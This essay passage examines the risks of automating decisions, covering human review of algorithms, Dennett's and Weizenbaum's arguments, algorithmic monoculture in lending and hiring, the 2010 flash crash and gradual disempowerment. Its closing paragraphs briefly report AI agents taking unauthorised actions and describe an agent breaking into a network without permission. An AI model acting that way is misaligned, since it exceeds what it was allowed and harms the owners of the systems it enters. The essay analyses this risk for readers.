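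The evidence from Allegheny County suggests that Green's first claim is too sweeping, since staff with their own information can catch some errors. His second claim can still hold, because the presence of reviewers is no reason to trust a system if the agency has never measured how many errors they catch. The same doubt applies to the staff reviews of the veterans' contracts.

Green doesn't want governments to abandon human review, and the benefit cases support him. Robodebt did far more damage once staff no longer had to investigate each mismatch. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it should have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and present evidence that it improves staff decisions and that the planned human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's justification. This would be slow, and someone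 would have to decide how much evidence is enough. But it puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is the only party that can run the tests.

### Ways to make review work better

Some experimental evidence supports combining payment with feedback. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants overrode wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the others. They also followed right advice more often (92.2 percent compared with 87.6 percent), so they had not simply become more suspicious. In the example of 1,000 cases, these rates would reduce total errors from about 158 to 103, still more than the 50 with no reviewer.

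The experiment cannot separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues offered payment without feedback and saw only modest improvements, which suggests that feedback matters, though the tasks were very different.

Another option is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it than when it simply came with an explanation. They liked these arrangements less, so staff might look for ways around them. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial had similar instructions about when to turn on the software's marks, but the trial did not test the effect of those instructions separately.

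Training people about AI may not be enough for them to catch its errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in how such systems work and fail.

Feedback is hard to provide in many workplaces. A doctor who approves a chatbot's prescription renewal may never learn that it harmed the patient. An organisation can provide feedback by adding test cases with known answers to the reviewer's queue and telling her afterwards how she did. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The test cases would also measure how often she corrects wrong advice and how often she mistakenly overrides right advice. With an estimate of how often the system is wrong, the organisation could work out whether her review removes more errors than it adds.

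## The argument that widespread automation is dangerous

In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) argued that a society handing over thousands of decisions to AI systems, one at a time, was a more pressing danger than machines that outsmart people and take over. An organisation can measure how often its staff catch a system's errors, but the effects of handing over decisions across a whole society are much harder to predict.

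### Dennett's argument

The essay is short and informal, but its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each handover makes sense by itself, because the machine does that particular task better or more cheaply than a person.
2. People credit machines with understanding they lack, so they give them tasks outside their design and trust the results.
3. People lose skills they stop using, so they become helpless when the machines fail.
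4. A society that keeps accepting such offers will therefore give machines authority beyond their competence.

Dennett's examples range from pocket calculators to medical diagnosis. He saw nothing wrong with handing over the drudgery of thought, as long as people didn't fool themselves about the machines or let their own skills decay. The real danger, he wrote, was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

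He also conceded that if a system diagnoses patients more reliably than human experts, doctors have a moral obligation to use it, whether or not it thinks. His objection therefore applies only when people rely on a machine for tasks it does badly, and someone has to find out which tasks those are. His own example shows how hard that can be. He thought diagnosis might prove the best use of the technology behind IBM's Watson, but Watson's cancer software disappointed hospitals, and IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

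### Evidence for the premises

The first premise is true of some handovers, such as the one to the mammogram software. But the Epic Sepsis Model and Robodebt looked like good offers only because nobody had tested them properly. Adopting poorly tested systems is a less subtle danger than the one Dennett described, and it is easier to prevent.

The classic illustration of the second premise is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

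Experiments on over-reliance have since confirmed that people often follow a chatbot's wrong advice. This shows that they trust it too much, but not that they think it understands. People also trust calculators without thinking that calculators understand arithmetic. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that people trust chatbots because they take fluent writing as a sign of knowledge. He and his colleagues had 50 people and six language models rate the credibility of news sources. The ratings were often similar, but the models' justifications relied on patterns in language, while people's relied on facts and experience. The study is evidence about how models differ from people, but it didn't test whether readers mistake one for the other.

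The evidence on skill loss is mixed, since one colonoscopy study found a drop in unassisted performance and another did not. The conclusion that widespread automation is dangerous is the least supported part of the argument. Australia stopped Robodebt and Michigan stopped using its computer to decide fraud cases, though only after great harm, so governments can take back authority they should never have given a machine. The danger would grow only if organisations had a reason to keep using systems that do more harm than good.

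### When somebody else pays for the mistakes

A firm can have a reason to automate if most of the harm from errors falls on other people, even when software makes more errors than its staff. Suppose a company handles 100,000 complaints a year. A clerk costs $5 per complaint and gets 2 percent of them wrong, while software costs $1 and gets 5 percent wrong. Each error costs the company $50 and the customer $200.

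| | Company | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower handling costs | +$400,000 | $0 | +$400,000 |
| 3,000 extra errors | −$150,000 | −$600,000 | −$750,000 |
| Result | +$250,000 | −$600,000 | −$350,000 |

In general, let s be the saving per case, d the increase in the error rate, f the cost of an error to the firm and o its cost to others. The firm gains from automating if s > d × f, but the change is worthwhile overall only if s > d × (f + o). A firm can therefore gain from a change that isn't worthwhile overall, even if nobody there is malicious or overestimates the software. In this example, a rule that made the company pay customers at least $84 for each error would remove its reason to switch.

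Customers who notice the errors may go elsewhere, which gives the company some reason to care. Benefit claimants and defendants have no such choice.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation that is just good enough for firms to adopt but hardly raises productivity. Their examples include self-checkout machines and automated customer service. If software handled each complaint for $4.90 instead of the clerk's $5, the company would still switch. The clerk would lose her job, and the gain of 10 cents per complaint would do little to create work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo are concerned with jobs and wages rather than mistaken decisions, but the two problems can combine. Software that saves $4 per complaint looks highly productive in the company's accounts, but it is worse than so-so when customers' losses are included. Society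 gains the full $400,000 saving only if the clerks find equally valuable work.

#### A bridge with uneven spans

The 5 percent error rate in the example also doesn't show where the errors occur. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) studies AI that is excellent at one task and confidently wrong at another that looks similar. He compares it to a bridge whose pylons are the questions the AI can answer correctly, with planks between them that sag more the longer the span.

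Suppose a bridge's spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who counts each span equally gets an average of 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so her average, weighted by distance, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she needs an average below 6 metres, the bridge passes the engineer's test but is unsafe for her. A benchmark that gives every region of knowledge equal weight can mislead users in the same way, because their questions fall more often in the wide gaps.

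Doubling the number of pylons under a bridge shortens its spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is now safe enough, but a person crossing it is still on the longer spans for 80 percent of the distance. Gans uses this example to explain why models can improve greatly on average and still make surprising mistakes.

In the full model, a user who can't see the pylons should rely on the AI only if the average gap she meets is no longer than 6q, where q is the benefit of a correct answer, compared with her next best option, divided by the cost of an error. Gans counts only the user's own gains and losses, but if others share the losses, q rises and the user will accept longer gaps. The complaints company bears $50 of each $250 loss, so its q is five times as high as it would be if it bore the whole loss. A company in that position that would otherwise accept average gaps of up to 6 metres will accept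 gaps of up to 30.

The model also predicts the opposite mistake, that someone who can't tell which tasks an AI does reliably may refuse to use it at all, even though it would help her with many of them. Telling users where a system is reliable would reduce both mistakes. Dennett later proposed something like this. Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, quotes his view that people who build systems that deliberately conceal their gaps should go to jail. He also wanted the law to make advertisers disclose a system's shortcomings. But developers can disclose only the gaps they know about, so the rule would achieve little without independent testing.

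### Decisions that should stay with people

Weizenbaum took a more radical view than Dennett. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not delegate some decisions to computers even if computers could make them well. He recalled a debate in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought the question missed the point because a computer does not share human life, so its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. He objected to putting a computer in any role that calls for respect, understanding or love between people.

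Dennett's objection to a machine no longer applies once tests show that the machine is reliable. Weizenbaum's objection concerns what people owe one another, so no trial could refute or support it.

Weizenbaum's argument is more convincing for some decisions than others. The purpose of reading a mammogram is to find out whether there is a tumour, and a patient loses little if a machine does it. When a judge sentences someone, she also holds that person to account on behalf of a community, and it is reasonable to want a member of that community to do this. Still, an innocent defendant would surely rather be cleared by a machine than convicted by a sympathetic judge. Anyone who accepts the argument has to say how many more wrongful decisions they would accept to keep a human judge.

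### One mistake repeated everywhere

The costs considered so far add up case by case. Errors can do a different kind of harm when many organisations make them about the same people. These correlated errors occur when organisations rely on the same or similar systems.

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular good applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is one in ten. Among 1,000 good applicants who each try every lender, there will be about 1,000 wrongful rejections either way. Independent lenders spread them over about 650 people, who can all borrow elsewhere, while a shared model rejects the same 100 people ten times each.

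Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that such examples assume, without stating it, that lenders would make more loans if they decided independently. If the ten lenders together have money for only 900 loans, 100 good applicants will go without, whatever system the lenders use. A shared model then changes who misses out, but not how many. The same is true when the number of jobs is fixed. They also doubt that a shared model would exclude the same people year after year, since any decent model would respond to new qualifications or a better work record.

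This is a good reply for jobs and, roughly, for loans, but it doesn't apply to decisions where the number of people who can benefit isn't fixed. If every hospital uses software that overlooks the same kind of tumour, no other patient is diagnosed instead, and a second opinion from another hospital is much less useful. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work for this sort of reason.

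#### Better software, worse hiring

When decision-makers all use the same ranking, the average quality of their decisions can also fall, even if the ranking is more accurate than the people it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm either has its own recruiters rank the applicants or uses an algorithm that gives any firm using it the same ranking.

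The theorem has two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should use, regardless of what the other firm does, even though both firms would do better if neither used it.

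A small example shows how this happens. Three applicants are worth $20,000, $10,000 and nothing to either firm. Each firm's recruiters rank them correctly half the time and otherwise put them in a random order. The shared software does the same, but ranks them correctly 53 percent of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the software |
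|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | $12,708 | $12,621 |
| Firm uses the software | $12,946 | $12,650 |

Each firm does better with the software whichever method the other uses, so both use it and get $12,650 each. If both had kept their recruiters, each would have got $12,708. When the software ranks the best applicant last, both firms miss her, whereas a second team of recruiters might have spotted her.

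The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and it disappears if the software is right 55 percent of the time. The theorem proves that firms can fall into this trap, but it doesn't show that they often do. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a model of hiring that monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan add that one system could combine many independent assessments and do better than any of them, although collecting those assessments may cost too much to be practical.

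They take more seriously the objection that, if a shared platform stops showing recruiters a good candidate after an unlucky start, nobody may ever discover the mistake. In their simulations, separate systems found the best options more often, because each had its own chance to try them. They note that large platforms such as LinkedIn already reduce this problem by sometimes showing options that look less promising.

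#### How often models make the same mistake

Buying AI models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

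Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. The study did not measure how much more often, so we can't tell whether replacing people with models would make errors more correlated. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers also share biases, for instance in favour of attractive applicants and against those with foreign accents.

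Polling several models does not reliably correct their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Shared errors explain part of this gap, but weaker models can also outvote a stronger one. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user would not know which one to believe.

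Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest for the same job. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. When firms could make offers until they filled their posts, sharing one model meant that successful applicants more often got jobs they preferred, but the firms hired fewer of the best people.

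*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The applications went through pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation of wider job searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below one in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

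The researchers contrast this with an experiment in which other economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American firms, and rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But the economists designed those applications to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so even separate recruiters would agree about some of them. The comparison therefore probably overstates the effect of using one vendor. The study also does not establish how many of the rejections were mistakes. No applicant in the simulation was rejected by all 495 models tested, which suggests that applying more widely would have helped.

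### Programs that react to one another

Automated systems can also cause trouble together without all making the same error. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down about 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast.

That September, the two federal market regulators jointly reported that an investment company had used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange then paused trading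 for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

Each program did roughly what its designers intended, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the danger. Researchers still disagree about how much the large sale contributed, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with fake orders. Human traders have caused far worse crashes, as in 1929. Automation added speed, and a pause too short for most people to act was enough to stop the cycle.

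### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that automation could end in catastrophe even if the machines do their jobs well. Their premise is that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. American consumers account for about 70 percent of total spending, and workers receive about 60 percent of national income. Governments need citizens' taxes and labour.

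If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and people would have less power to influence the economy by buying, striking or refusing to work. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Those companies could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. Firms that kept people in charge would lose out to firms that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues think that, without any AI seeking power, this could eventually leave people unable to influence what happens to them, or even to afford necessities.

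This resembles Dennett's series of sensible steps, but the reliable machines he concedes would make this problem worse, because people are needed less as machines improve. The figures on spending and wages show how much the economy depends on people now, but they don't show that governments would abandon people if it didn't. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Many are undemocratic, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them.

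*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic argument unconvincing because people would still own capital, which would bring in a large income. But it accepts that these owners might be a small fraction of humanity. Everyone else would depend on the owners' generosity or on governments that redistribute the income, and the dispute is over whether governments would keep doing so.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who saw that they were losing influence would form movements, demand new laws and fight back, as they have during earlier technological changes. He expects more conflict and more varied outcomes than a steady decline would bring. This is a strong objection to the claim that the outcome is likely, but a weaker one to the claim that it is possible,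 since resistance may come too late if workers wait until employers no longer need them.

### The cost of waiting and the fear of capable systems

Holding back automation also harms people when the automated system is safer than the humans it would replace. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than its benchmark for human drivers. Its cars drive 4 million miles a week, so taking them off the road for one week would lead to about 12 more injury crashes, if the benchmark is right and passengers travelled the same distance in human-driven cars. A hospital that refuses to use a better diagnostic system harms its patients in the same way, though less visibly.

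Adopting the sepsis model too quickly also caused problems, so how much is lost by waiting depends on whether the system works. Organisations can often find out without making everyone wait, by running a randomised trial like the Swedish one.

Dennett thought fear of superintelligent machines distracted people from the danger of clueless ones. By 2026 many AI researchers feared capable systems more, because a system that pursues the wrong goal skilfully can do more damage than one that fails at its task. That year, AI companies reported several cases of their agents taking unauthorised actions.

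An AI system can perform a task well without understanding what it is doing. For example, an agent may be very good at breaking into a computer network yet fail to grasp that it has no permission to be there. Dennett's advice to keep machines within their competence would not prevent such a break-in, because breaking in is within the agent's competence. Its operators would need to limit what it can access and stop it when it exceeds those limits.
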